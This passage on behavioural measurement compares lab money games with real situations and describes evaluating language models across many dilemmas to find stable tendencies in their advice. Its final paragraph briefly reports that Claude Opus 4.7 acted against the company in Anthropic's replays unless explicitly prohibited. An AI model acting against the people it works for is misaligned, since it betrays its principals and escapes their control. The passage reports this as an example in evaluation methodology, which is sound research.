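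The calculation also assumes that laboratory games are as closely related to outside situations as to each other, which was not true in Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez's data. If every game involves an experimenter watching people divide money they did not earn, averaging more games measures behaviour under those conditions more precisely but doesn't remove their influence. The situations have to vary in the features that might affect behaviour, including who is watching, what is at stake and where the money came from.

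Language models make this easier because an evaluator can put the same model through hundreds of situations. In the risk study, models' average scores on the 508 participants' dilemmas agreed well with their averages on the 26 chat dilemmas, even though the dilemmas came from different people and sources. This is good evidence of a stable tendency in how models give advice. To predict that advice, an evaluator would do better to use a varied sample of real dilemmas than more lotteries, whose results barely agreed even with each other.

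An average can still hide the conditions that change a model's behaviour. For example, an explicit prohibition stopped Claude Opus 4.7 from acting against the company in Anthropic's replays, but averaging the replays with and without the prohibition would hide this effect.
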